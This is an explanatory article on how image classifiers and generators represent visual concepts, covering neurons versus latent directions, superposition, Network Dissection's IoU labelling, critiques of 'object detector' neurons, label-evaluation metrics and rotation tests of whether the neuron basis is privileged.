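# Where neural networks hold visual concepts: latent directions and individual neurons

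## What do "neuron", "direction" and "concept" mean here?

An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of steps called layers, whose settings (the weights) come from training on examples. Some networks take in a photograph and return a label for what it shows, while others generate new images. Both kinds seem to learn concepts that nobody taught them. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined one network that classifies scenes and one that generates them. In each, they found components that match trees, though neither network had ever received the label "tree".

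A network might hold such a concept in a single component, which researchers could then find, switch off or turn up. Or the concept might exist only as a pattern across many components, each of which also takes part in other patterns. Since about 2014, researchers have investigated this by studying the single components of classifiers and the spaces of codes from which generators make images. Work on classifiers and work on generators use different terms for the same underlying geometry.

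### A layer as a space

Given an image, a layer outputs a list of numbers called activations. This list can be treated as a vector, so each image becomes a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A neuron is one entry of the list, and so one axis of the space. Most image networks use convolutional layers, which run the same small pattern-matcher (a filter) over every position of the picture. Each filter produces a grid of values called a channel, and in these layers "neuron" means the whole channel. Many papers call it a "unit" instead. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the classifier that Bau and colleagues studied, has 512 channels, each a 14-by-14 grid.

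A direction is a vector of length one in this space. It assigns a weight to every neuron, and one reads it by projection, also called the dot product, which multiplies each neuron's activation by its weight and adds up the results. If a direction gives one neuron a weight of 1 and all others 0, the projection equals that neuron's activation, so a neuron is a special case of a direction. Each neuron in the next layer also computes a weighted sum of the current layer's activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the network itself can therefore pick out whatever lies along a direction in a single step.

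The idea that concepts lie along directions is a hypothesis. In its usual form, each concept has its own direction, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. The network may compute these strengths from the pixels in an arbitrarily complicated way, as long as the last step, from strengths to activations, is this sum. Elhage and colleagues think the evidence favours this hypothesis, but they do not treat it as obvious.

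We can plot the activations of a layer with only two neurons on a graph, with neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and neuron 2 on the vertical. In this example, "tree" lies along (1,0) and "striped" lies along the diagonal, (1,1)/√2, where dividing by √2 makes the length one. A picture with a tree of strength 1 and no stripes is at (1,0). One with stripes of strength 1 and no tree is at about (0.71, 0.71), and one with both at strength 1 is at about (1.71, 0.71).

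When we read the concepts back, a high value in neuron 1 could mean either one, because the tree sets it to 1 and the stripes set it to 0.71. Projecting onto the diagonal gives 1 for the stripes, but also 0.71 for a tree with no stripes, because the two directions are not at right angles. Elhage and colleagues call this leakage "interference". In this layer, we can still read both concepts exactly. Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 gives the strength of the tree, and neuron 2 times √2 gives the strength of the stripes. So the direction along which a network writes a concept need not be the direction that reads it best, and the weights of a trained probe (a simple classifier that reads a concept from activations) don't necessarily show where the network writes that concept.

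In most layers, the axes differ from other directions because the layer applies a non-linear function to each coordinate separately, for instance by setting negative values to zero. The axes are then called a privileged basis. In a purely linear network, one could rotate all the activations and rotate the next layer's weights to match, and the network would behave exactly as before with different "neurons". Some papers, such as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), reserve the word "neuron" for axes in a privileged basis, while *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) applies it to any single dimension of any component. A privileged basis is a reason to expect concepts to align with the axes, but it doesn't guarantee that they will, and researchers still dispute how far they do in practice.

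### Concepts, and four words for how a layer holds them

Definitions of "concept" vary. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) reports one that requires a concept to matter for the model's decisions, and another that includes anything natural language can describe. The stricter definition excludes any property that a network represents but does not use, and whether networks have such properties is one of the things to find out. Under the looser definition, a concept is a property that people can name and label in images, such as "tree", "striped" or "smiling". If a generated image can show it to a greater or lesser degree, like age or hair colour, it is also an attribute. Elhage and colleagues raise a problem with the looser definition. A network may represent something useful for which people have no word, and a search that starts from a list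 of words will not find it.

In the two-neuron drawing, "tree" is localised because a single neuron represents it. "Striped" is distributed because the network represents it with a pattern across both neurons, which neither can reproduce alone. Sajjad and colleagues draw much the same contrast between "focused" and "group" neurons. Neuron 1 is polysemantic because it responds to two unrelated concepts.

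Superposition means that a layer holds more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. People often confuse it with polysemanticity and distributed representation. Gurnee and colleagues, who work on language models, distinguish the three by the evidence each requires. Studying one neuron can show that it is polysemantic, and studying one concept can show that it is distributed, but demonstrating superposition requires counting concepts across the whole layer. The drawing so far has a polysemantic neuron and a distributed concept but no superposition, because it holds two concepts in two dimensions. Adding "door" along (0,1) makes three concepts. A picture with a tree and a door, each of strength 1, then lands on (1,1), the same point as a picture with only stripes of strength 1.41, so the two pictures cannot be told apart from their coordinates. Real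 networks can still work despite this ambiguity, as long as the concepts that produce it seldom occur together.

If a layer is superposed, meaning it carries more concepts than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several concepts. But a layer can be superposed without any concept being distributed across neurons. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Together they carry 200 concepts, each on a single neuron. Since a text is hardly ever both Python code and a romance novel, you can tell from the context which of a neuron's two concepts is present.

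How many neurons count as polysemantic depends on where people draw the boundaries of concepts. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons "faceted", because all three are cutlery, and reserve "polysemantic" for neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as dice and poetry. They admit that this distinction is currently subjective.

### Four kinds of model

An image classifier takes an image and returns a score for each of a fixed set of labels. The VGG-16 network that Bau and colleagues examined passes a photograph through 13 convolutional layers and three further layers to classify it as one of 365 kinds of scene. Its activations are the values computed between the photograph and the label. The network classified 53.3% of held-out photographs correctly, compared with 0.27% for random guessing.

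A generative adversarial network, or GAN, starts from random numbers and ends with an image. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. The generator G turns a random vector z into an image G(z), and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. Write x for a real image and E for an average. Training then adjusts D to raise, and G to lower, the quantity

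E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

If the networks had unlimited capacity and the discriminator D reached its optimum at every step, the generator would eventually match the distribution of the training images, and D would output ½ for every image. After training, the generator can produce images without the discriminator. Its input vector z is the latent code, and the space of all such codes is the latent space. We can look for a concept either in the code or in the activations of the layers between the code and the image. In the Progressive GAN that Bau and colleagues studied, the code has 512 numbers, and 15 convolutional layers turn it into an image of 256 by 256 pixels.

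A variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, has an encoder as well as a decoder. The encoder takes an image and returns a mean and a variance for each coordinate of a latent code. The decoder takes a code drawn from that distribution and is trained to reconstruct the image. Training also keeps the codes close to a standard Gaussian, in which the coordinates are independent with mean zero and variance one, so one can generate a new image by drawing a code from that Gaussian and decoding it. The review *Generative Modeling* (2025) treats the VAE as a nonlinear form of factor analysis. The encoder gives every existing photograph a place in the latent space, which a plain GAN does not provide.

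Diffusion models are behind today's leading image generators, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (Lu, 2026). Training adds noise to images in many small steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to predict the noise so that it can be removed. Generation starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step until an image is left. A latent diffusion model does all this in the compressed code of an autoencoder rather than on pixels. It is much less clear here what counts as the latent code. It could be the starting noise or the partly denoised image at any step. The denoising network, usually a U-Net (a convolutional network that shrinks the picture and enlarges it again) or a transformer, also has its own activations, which it computes afresh at each step.

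### Detecting and causing

A classifier takes an existing image as input. If one of its neurons is active wherever a photograph shows an aeroplane, the aeroplane made it active, so it is fair to call the neuron a detector. In a generator, neurons become active before there is an image. Bau and colleagues found one, number 381, that is active where a kitchen image shows a lampshade. This neuron is part of the computation that produces the image, so it cannot be detecting the lampshade.

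A neuron in a generator can match a concept without causing it to appear in the image. Every activation in a given layer depends on the same code z, so a neuron may become more active when a lampshade appears because the same part of z drives both, while other neurons produce the lampshade. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) make this point in *GAN Dissection*, so they force neurons off or on and observe how the image changes. They also note that a layer must contain the information that a tree is visible, because the remaining layers compute the whole image from that layer, so the useful question is how the layer encodes the information.

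A VAE has an encoder that responds to images and a decoder that produces them. A diffusion model combines these two roles more closely, because at each step the network responds to a partly formed image and then changes it.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who reports finding "the smile neuron" may mean that a smile can be detected from its activation, that the network uses it, or that changing it changes only the smile, and each claim needs different evidence.

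A neuron could respond perfectly to stripes while every weight leading out of it is zero. Stripes could then be read from it without error, but removing it would change nothing, because the rest of the network never receives its value. In VGG-16, neuron 150 matches aeroplanes, although the training labels included "runway" and "hangar" but no "airplane". Bau and colleagues set a threshold on this one neuron and separated aeroplanes from other objects in a different collection of photographs with 85.6% balanced accuracy, against 50% for guessing. This shows that aeroplanes can be read from the neuron, but not that the network uses it. Testing for use requires an ablation, which forces a neuron to zero (or to its average) and measures what changes. The four neurons that mattered most for recognising ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. When the same researchers switched them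 off, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe this gap in terms of causal inference. A probe provides evidence of association and an ablation provides evidence about an intervention, and evidence of association is not enough to support a claim about an intervention. In their examples, which come from language models, a probe can be highly accurate even though pushing activations along the same direction does not reliably change behaviour. The claim of exclusive control is also about an intervention, but testing it requires checking more of the output. For example, someone who increases a smile must also check whether the age, hair or background changed. Evidence of control does not establish use, because forcing a neuron to a value it never takes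 in normal operation may well change the picture but reveals little about how the network normally generates it.

Two preprints from June 2026 show, in opposite ways, that the parts of a network from which a concept can be read may differ from the parts that control it. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) studies language models and reads concepts from the plus or minus signs of individual coordinates. Each coordinate carries some readable information about the concept, but no single coordinate controls it. Flipping a concept's signs lowers the model's scores for words that belong to it, but only once the flip covers about 200 to 500 coordinates.

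*DifFRACT* (2026) reports the reverse case in a diffusion model that generates images. The experiment compares two sets of five features, which are directions that a small auxiliary network has learned from the model's activations. The first set is active on the concept's own tokens, which are small pieces of what the model processes. The second set is active on other tokens with a related meaning but not on the concept's own, yet it influences the concept through the model's computation. Over 48 images for each set, suppressing the second set kept the object's shape but removed its identity in 87.5% of cases, compared with 27.1% for the first. Suppressing the first set replaced or removed the object altogether in 45.8% of cases, compared with 6.3% for the second. A search that ranks features by how strongly they respond to a concept can therefore miss the ones that control what the object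 is, though the experiment cannot establish how common this is because both sets come from a single graph of influences inside the model.

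## How is a single neuron in an image classifier matched to a concept?

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to collect the images that activate it most and ask people what the images have in common. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) reported that some neurons in networks trained only to recognise scenes act as object detectors. But human descriptions take a long time to gather, and later networks have many more neurons. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) therefore replaced the people with a labelled collection of images and a formula.

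### The procedure

The collection is called Broden, short for "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset". It merges five existing data sets, which label objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel and give textures and scenes one label for the whole image. A program then adds one of eleven colour names to every pixel. The researchers merged synonyms and ignored positional distinctions, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". Broden has 1,197 concepts, but its coverage is uneven. On average, a scene label has 38 example images, an object label has 491, and a colour label has 59,250.

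The researchers run every image in Broden through the network once, without further training. For each neuron k, they record the activation at every position in every image and find the threshold T that only 0.5% of these activations exceed. Because each neuron has its own threshold, a neuron that produces large values everywhere gains no advantage.

A channel's grid is much coarser than the picture. VGG-16's 14-by-14 grid, for example, has to cover an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The method enlarges the grid to the size of the labels by bilinear interpolation, which fills in each missing value with a weighted average of its nearest neighbours. Every pixel whose value reaches T then counts as firing. Write M(x) for the firing pixels in image x and L(x) for the pixels labelled with concept c. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

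IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The bars count pixels, and each sum runs over all the images before the division. A neuron's score therefore falls when it fires in images that don't contain the concept. Some of the source data sets lack entire categories of labels, so the sums include only images with at least one label in the same category as c.

A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeds 0.04. If several concepts exceed this threshold, the neuron is labelled with the highest-scoring one. Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by its number of "unique detectors", which is the number of different concepts among the labels, so ten neurons labelled "dog" add only one to the count.

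### What an IoU of 7% means

Suppose the images contain 100,000 pixels. A neuron's strongest 0.5% of activations cover 500 pixels, the concept covers 1,000, and the two overlap on 100. The union is 500 + 1,000 − 100 = 1,400 pixels, so the IoU is 100/1,400, or about 7%. That is enough to match the neuron to the concept, although only 20% of the neuron's 500 pixels lie on the concept and they cover only 10% of the concept's area.

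This overlap is still far above chance. The concept covers 1% of all pixels, so if a neuron fired at random, about 5 of its 500 pixels would fall on the concept, for an IoU of 0.3%. Passing the test is therefore evidence of a real association between the neuron and the concept, though it may be a loose one.

A low score doesn't always mean a poor match. If sky covered 12,500 pixels, a neuron that fired on 500 of them and nowhere else would score exactly 4% and fail. The activation threshold fixes how many pixels a neuron can fire on, so it limits the score for any concept that fills a large part of many pictures.

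### Do people accept the labels?

Bau and colleagues checked Network Dissection's labels on AlexNet, an early classifier with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5), which they had trained on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. For each neuron, raters saw 15 images, with the patches that activated it most highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of those patches. Each phrase came from either Network Dissection or a person, and the raters did not know which. In conv5 they judged 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones descriptive. In conv1 the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden's colours and textures describe only a minority of conv1's neurons well.

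*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, breaks these figures down by category. Among conv5 neurons, raters accepted 75% of the automatic object labels but only 39% of the automatic texture labels. They accepted 96% of the human descriptions of texture neurons. Sometimes both descriptions are plausible. For example, human annotators described one conv4 neuron as a "windows" detector, while the algorithm labelled it "chequered".

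This check may make the labels look better than they are, because it included only neurons for which people had already found a valid description (194 of 256 in conv5). The raters also saw only the patches that activated each neuron most strongly, so their approval doesn't show whether the label fits the neuron's other activations.

### Which concepts the neurons match

Colours and textures are the most common labels in AlexNet's first two layers, and objects and parts become more common towards conv5. When Bau and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of several networks, the deep ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more than networks trained on single objects, perhaps because recognising objects helps a network recognise the scene they are in. Networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors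 but few object detectors. One of these, trained to add colour to grey photographs, had almost no colour detectors because it never received colour as input.

The number of unique detectors also depends on the layer's width. Widening AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 neurons produced many more unique detectors with almost no change in accuracy. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of neurons, VGG ranked first instead of ResNet.

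The researchers also followed individual neurons through training. Two neurons matched "road" before they matched "car" and "airplane". When the researchers retrained an AlexNet on scenes after it had been trained on objects, 139 of the 256 neurons in conv5 kept their labels. Another neuron's label changed from white dogs to waterfalls. The old and new concepts often had similar colours or textures, so some neurons may respond to something visually simpler than the concept they are labelled with.

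In their 2020 study of VGG-16, Bau and colleagues raised the share of activations that count as firing from 0.5% to 1% and replaced Broden's labels with the output of a segmentation network, which assigns concepts to pixels automatically. With these automatic labels, they could test 1,825 concepts on scene photographs that the classifier had not seen in training. The 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer, conv5_3, matched 93 concepts (51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours), many of them with several neurons each. Two layers earlier, conv5_1 matched fewer objects (28) but slightly more parts (25).

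The aeroplane neuron, number 150, has an IoU of 9.0% with the regions the segmentation network marks as aeroplanes. Its balanced accuracy is 85.6% on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 object labels. The IoU can be low while the accuracy is high because IoU depends on how closely the region where the neuron fires matches the aeroplane's outline, while accuracy depends only on whether the neuron's peak activation anywhere in the picture exceeds 23.4.

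Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of aeroplane pictures above the threshold and the share of other pictures below it. Only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are aeroplanes. If both shares were 85.6%, then in a set with one picture from each class, about 1.7 of the 2 aeroplane pictures would be above the threshold, but so would about 144 of the other 998. Almost 99% of the pictures above the threshold would therefore show something other than an aeroplane.

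### How selective is an "object detector"?

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, measured this directly in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using the 721,536 photographs that it classified correctly. The 2014 study had called a neuron an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same thing. By this test, neuron 1199 in layer fc6, which comes after the convolutional layers, is a monarch butterfly detector, because 59 of its top 60 images show monarch butterflies.

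But the photographs include 1,241 monarchs, so the top 60 contain fewer than 5% of them, and another 72 monarchs do not activate the neuron at all. Lowering the threshold includes more butterflies, but also many more images of other things. Gale and colleagues report that, at the threshold that best separates monarchs from the rest, over 99% of the images above it are not monarchs.

That last figure is high largely because monarchs are rare, making up about one in 580 of the photographs. Even a threshold that excluded 90% of the other pictures would let in about 72,000 of them, so a neuron can be strongly associated with monarchs and still produce a high proportion of false alarms. The low hit rate is harder to dismiss, because a threshold strict enough to make the neuron reliable misses about 95% of the monarchs.

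Gale and colleagues then tested the neurons with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in two versions of GoogLeNet and in VGG-16. None reached the 75% criterion, and one scored zero. The test somewhat disadvantages the neurons because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label. If a neuron responds to a bus in the background of a picture labelled as something else, the response counts as an error here but would count in the neuron's favour under IoU.

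Gale and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, the neuron must respond to most examples of the category and respond to them more often than to anything else. They conclude that the hidden layers they studied contain no such neurons. They think neuron 1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes.

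They also tested another labelling method, activation maximisation, which generates pictures that activate a neuron as strongly as possible. At least 80% of participants saw an object in these pictures for only 4.3% of the conv5 neurons, compared with 59.3% of the neurons in the output layer. People could describe a far larger share in the earlier check, 194 out of 256 neurons, but the two experiments used differently trained networks, and Gale's participants had to answer "no" if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture. Still, the share of neurons that seem interpretable depends on which pictures people see and what they may call a concept.

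Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, considers the 0.04 IoU cut-off surprisingly low and notes that Bau and colleagues do not explain it. He adds that even their best examples reach only about 30%. He also points out that in ResNet only a small fraction of the neurons pass the cut-off, about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any neuron, and up to 37 neurons match "airplane". Finally, he objects that a match is no evidence that the network uses the neuron.

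Bau and colleagues had partly answered the first point by showing that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the order in which networks rank. This justifies comparing networks by their counts, but not calling a particular neuron with an IoU of 5% a detector. The 30% maximum is less of a weakness than it seems, because even the segmentation network from the 2020 study, which was built to outline things, has a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects. That figure is an average over hundreds of classes, though, while the 30% belongs to the best neurons. The 37 aeroplane neurons are a more serious problem for the claim that the concept has a single location.

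### Missing words and weaker activations

Network Dissection can only give a neuron a label from its vocabulary. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron may match a concept people would recognise immediately and still score badly because Broden has no label for it. A single label also describes some neurons poorly. In GoogLeNet, one neuron fires on both horses and dogs, and another on both white ellipsoids and jets.

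The threshold also discards everything below a neuron's strongest activations. To estimate how much this leaves out, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off each neuron of a ResNet-50 in turn and recorded how much the network's performance changed on each image. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for 1.5% of its total effect. The top 10% accounted for 31% and the top half for 77%. Strongly activating images matter more than others, but most of a neuron's effect comes from images that a method based on top activations ignores.

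A neuron can respond to different concepts at different activation levels. Neuron 136 in the last block of this network responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs, but labels based on its top activations include only the snow. Neuron 140 responds to birds at all activation levels, though the kind of bird varies with the level.

Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron by a weighted sum of concepts. For a neuron that responds to dogs and, more weakly, to other pets, the predicted activation would be

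w₁ · P(dog | image) + w₂ · P(pet | image),

where P is the probability that the concept is present. Human labels can supply these probabilities. So can SigLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase fits an image, and using it extends the vocabulary to thousands of English nouns. The method fits the weights on one part of the images and adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, stopping when another would barely improve the prediction.

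A different SigLIP model tested each description by predicting the neuron's activations on new images from the description alone. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.12 for Network Dissection's labels, 0.29 for weighted sums based on human labels, and 0.38 for weighted sums based on SigLIP. Using related models to write and test the descriptions could favour the SigLIP version, but its advantage remained when a model from another family did the testing.

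The improvement is large, but a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in a neuron's activation. The descriptions did worse in a stricter test, which replaces the real activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the network's outputs change. A perfect description would score 1, and always predicting the neuron's average would score 0. Network Dissection's labels scored 0.02 and the best weighted sums 0.07. Oikarinen and Weng think better descriptions and tests would help, but that much of the problem is that many neurons have no simple explanation.

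### Which scores can distinguish a good label from a bad one?

By 2025, researchers were judging neuron labels with many metrics, often without explaining their choice. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 of these metrics using two tests that start from a concept that describes a neuron well. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of the concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of labels by adding random ones, which makes it too broad. Either change makes the description worse, so the score should fall. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, both on real networks and in simulations of ideal neurons.

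The metrics "recall" and "precision" can be confused because papers define them differently. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the concept as a prediction of the neuron's activity, so their "recall" is the share of the neuron's firing that occurs where the concept is present. Gale and colleagues call the same quantity "precision" because they treat the neuron as a prediction of the concept. The table uses the 2025 names and gives the results for real networks.

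| Metric | What it measures | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of the neuron's firing that lies on the concept | 98.7% of neurons | 0.0% |
| Precision | Share of the concept on which the neuron fires | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | Share of inputs on which neuron and label agree | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Mean activation difference | Average activation with the concept minus average without it | 59.8% | 99.3% |
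| IoU | Overlap divided by union | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | How closely activation and label rise and fall together | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The neuron with an IoU of 7% shows why the first two metrics fail. If half of the concept's 1,000 pixels are deleted at random, about 50 of the 100 shared pixels remain. The neuron still fires on 10% of the concept, so precision does not change, but IoU falls to about 5%. If 1,000 random pixels are added to the concept instead, the overlap grows to about 104 pixels. Recall rises from 20% to 21%, even though the concept now describes the neuron less well, and IoU falls to about 4%.

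Five metrics passed: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score (which always ranks labels in the same order as IoU) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Two gave borderline results and the other eleven failed. Most of the failures occurred because concepts are rare. When almost every input lacks the concept and leaves the neuron inactive, those inputs dominate a metric such as accuracy, so changing the few remaining labels hardly affects it. For neurons active on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall passed the extra-labels test in the simulations.

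Researchers often save work by computing correlation on a sample made up half of top-activating inputs and half of random ones. Correlation failed when they computed it this way. Such a sample contains far too many strong activations, which makes the result behave more like recall.

These results weaken some of the evidence for Network Dissection. Asking raters whether a label fits a neuron's strongest patches effectively measures recall, so they can approve a label that is far too general, such as "animal" for a neuron that responds to pets. The aeroplane neuron's 85.6% is a kind of balanced accuracy that failed the missing-labels test, because it hardly changes if the neuron also responds to some other rare thing. The IoU score passed both tests, but Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing as a minimum requirement. Passing supports using IoU to choose between labels, but it doesn't justify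 the 0.04 cut-off or show that the winning label is a good one.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on neurons whose correct concept is known, such as those in a classifier's output layer, and measured how consistently each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores close to 0, correlation scored highest at 0.88, followed by IoU at 0.81 and recall at 0.67. The researchers think IoU does worse than correlation because it reduces each activation to "firing" or "not firing", which discards how strongly the neuron responds.

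## Are the neurons special, or would any set of directions do?

Labelling neurons one at a time makes sense only if single neurons are better places to look for concepts than other directions in the same layer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues argued in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that they are not. For each neuron they examined, they found the images that activated it most in a set held out of training. They then ranked the same images by the projection of their activations onto random directions, which are random combinations of the layer's neurons.

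On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron were nearly all 2s. Szegedy and colleagues described the neuron as sensitive to an upper round stroke or a lower straight one. The top images for one random direction were also 2s, and they gave the description "lower left loop". The results looked similar for photographs in AlexNet. They concluded that the semantic information is in the space as a whole rather than in the individual neurons. They based this on inspecting rows of pictures by eye, without a score or independent raters.

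### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues tested whether the neurons are special by replacing a layer's neurons with another set of directions and counting the concepts found. If most directions in the layer correspond to some concept, the replacement should change which concepts are found, but not how many. If training aligns concepts with the neurons, the number should fall.

"Network Dissection" took an AlexNet trained on scenes and multiplied the activations of the 256 neurons in its conv5 layer by a random orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates the space without changing lengths or angles. Each new coordinate is a projection onto one of 256 random directions at right angles to each other. The squared weights of each direction add to one, so a typical weight is about 1/√256, or 1/16, and each direction mixes a little of almost every neuron.

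This rotation loses no information. If f(x) is the layer's activations and g is everything the network does afterwards, a second network could take Qf(x), multiply it by the inverse rotation Qᵀ, and apply g. Its outputs would match the original's for every image. But when Bau and colleagues counted unique detectors (the different concepts that at least one coordinate matches), they found 80% fewer in the rotated layer. They also tried partial rotations Q^α, where α runs from 0 for no rotation to 1 for the full one, and the count fell as α increased.

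Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet's objects. The number of detectors fell in both, and it fell further in the scene network, which had more to begin with. They also tested whether a network could learn from rotated activations without being given the inverse rotation. They froze the convolutional layers and retrained the last three layers from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it, so the retrained layers can use the rotated activations almost as well as the original ones.

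### Why the two studies disagree

The main difference is which images they considered. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the strongest activations, while the IoU score covers the whole data set. In one example, Zhou and colleagues compared the best single neuron for "head" with the best direction for "head" in the rotated layer. The direction's top images looked highly consistent, but its IoU was lower than the neuron's. Anyone who saw only the top images could easily have thought the two equally good. Szegedy and colleagues noted that their analysis did not explain what happens on the remaining inputs.

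A direction's top images may also look alike only because a trained layer tends to give similar activations to similar images. If one handwritten 2 projects strongly onto a direction, other 2s in the same style probably will too, whatever the direction is.

Broden's limited vocabulary could also bias the rotation test, since a random direction might correspond to a consistent visual property that nobody has named. But the same is true of a neuron, so this could explain the 80% drop only if unnamed properties were much more common among random directions than among neurons.

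### What a ReLU does to the axes

The usual explanation for why training would favour the neurons is that the activation function, a non-linear step, makes their axes a privileged basis. The most common activation function in these networks is the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

A ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0), removing half of its squared length. If the vector is first rotated 45 degrees anticlockwise, it becomes (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged because it has no negative coordinate. Rotating back then recovers (1, −1).

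We can still make some changes before a ReLU and undo them afterwards without affecting the result. If we swap the two coordinates of (1, −1), apply the ReLU and swap back, we still get (1, 0). The same holds if we multiply each coordinate by a positive number and divide by it afterwards. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which invertible linear maps can be applied before an activation function and undone by a linear map after it. For a ReLU, these are exactly the reorderings of the neurons combined with positive rescalings. Without an activation function, every invertible linear map qualifies, including any rotation.

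This is consistent with the rotation test, where the outputs stayed the same because the inverse rotation came straight after the rotation, with no ReLU between them. Godfrey and colleagues also rotated the values that go *into* a ReLU, in a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They froze everything up to the rotated layer and retrained the later layers. The network lost considerably more accuracy than when they randomly reordered and rescaled its neurons instead.

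If the ReLU makes the neurons special, then rotating a layer that has no activation function should not reduce the number of detectors. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on three networks trained on ImageNet. Each block of the first, a standard ResNet-50, adds its result to its input and then applies a ReLU. Rotation reduced the share of neurons that matched a concept in this network, as it had in AlexNet. The share stayed level in a ResNet-50 trained without that final ReLU, and it rose in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function at that point.

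Both networks without the ReLU had far fewer matching neurons to begin with, so they had less to lose, although that would not explain a rise. The low starting number is itself what one would expect if ReLUs draw concepts towards the axes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) supports the same explanation with a different measurement. It reports that representations tend to line up with the basis that the activation function privileges, even when this is not the neuron basis. (A VAE's coordinates can be special for another reason, which comes from its training objective.)

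Networks with ReLUs still differ in how closely their concepts align with the axes. Batch normalisation standardises each neuron's activations during training. When Zhou and colleagues added it to AlexNet, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell sharply. They suggest that normalisation makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training. This is a guess, since batch normalisation rescales each neuron separately and does not itself rotate the axes.

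### Do separately trained networks share axes?

The rotation test depends on a list of concepts. Another approach, which needs no labels, is to compare the neurons of separately trained networks. If training pushes networks towards particular axes, these networks should end up with similar neurons, though probably in a different order.

*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) runs the same images through both networks, correlates every neuron in one with every neuron in the other, and finds the pairing with the highest average correlation. If one layer is wider, a neuron may split its weight among several partners, but every neuron in a layer must have the same total weight. This rule prevents a wide layer from seeming similar to everything. Suppose layer Z contains copies of all the neurons in X and Y, which have nothing in common. If each neuron could choose its best partner,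 X and Y would both match Z perfectly, but under the equal-weight rule each scores 50%.

Khosla and Williams then gradually rotated one of the two networks. The similarity declined as the rotation increased, whereas rotation would have made no difference if the axes were arbitrary. They found this for networks that differed only in their random starting weights, for a ResNet compared with a VGG, and for networks trained on different image collections. The agreement was above chance but far from complete.

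Godfrey and colleagues tested how closely the neurons of two networks correspond by connecting the early layers of one to the later layers of the other through a single added layer. When the added layer could compute any linear map plus a constant, the combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals, which classified about 91% of images correctly. When it could only reorder and rescale neurons, accuracy fell by less than about ten percentage points at all but one of the places they tried. So a good part of the difference between two networks is the order and scale of their neurons. The remaining gap suggests that some of what one network represents with a single neuron, the other represents with a combination.

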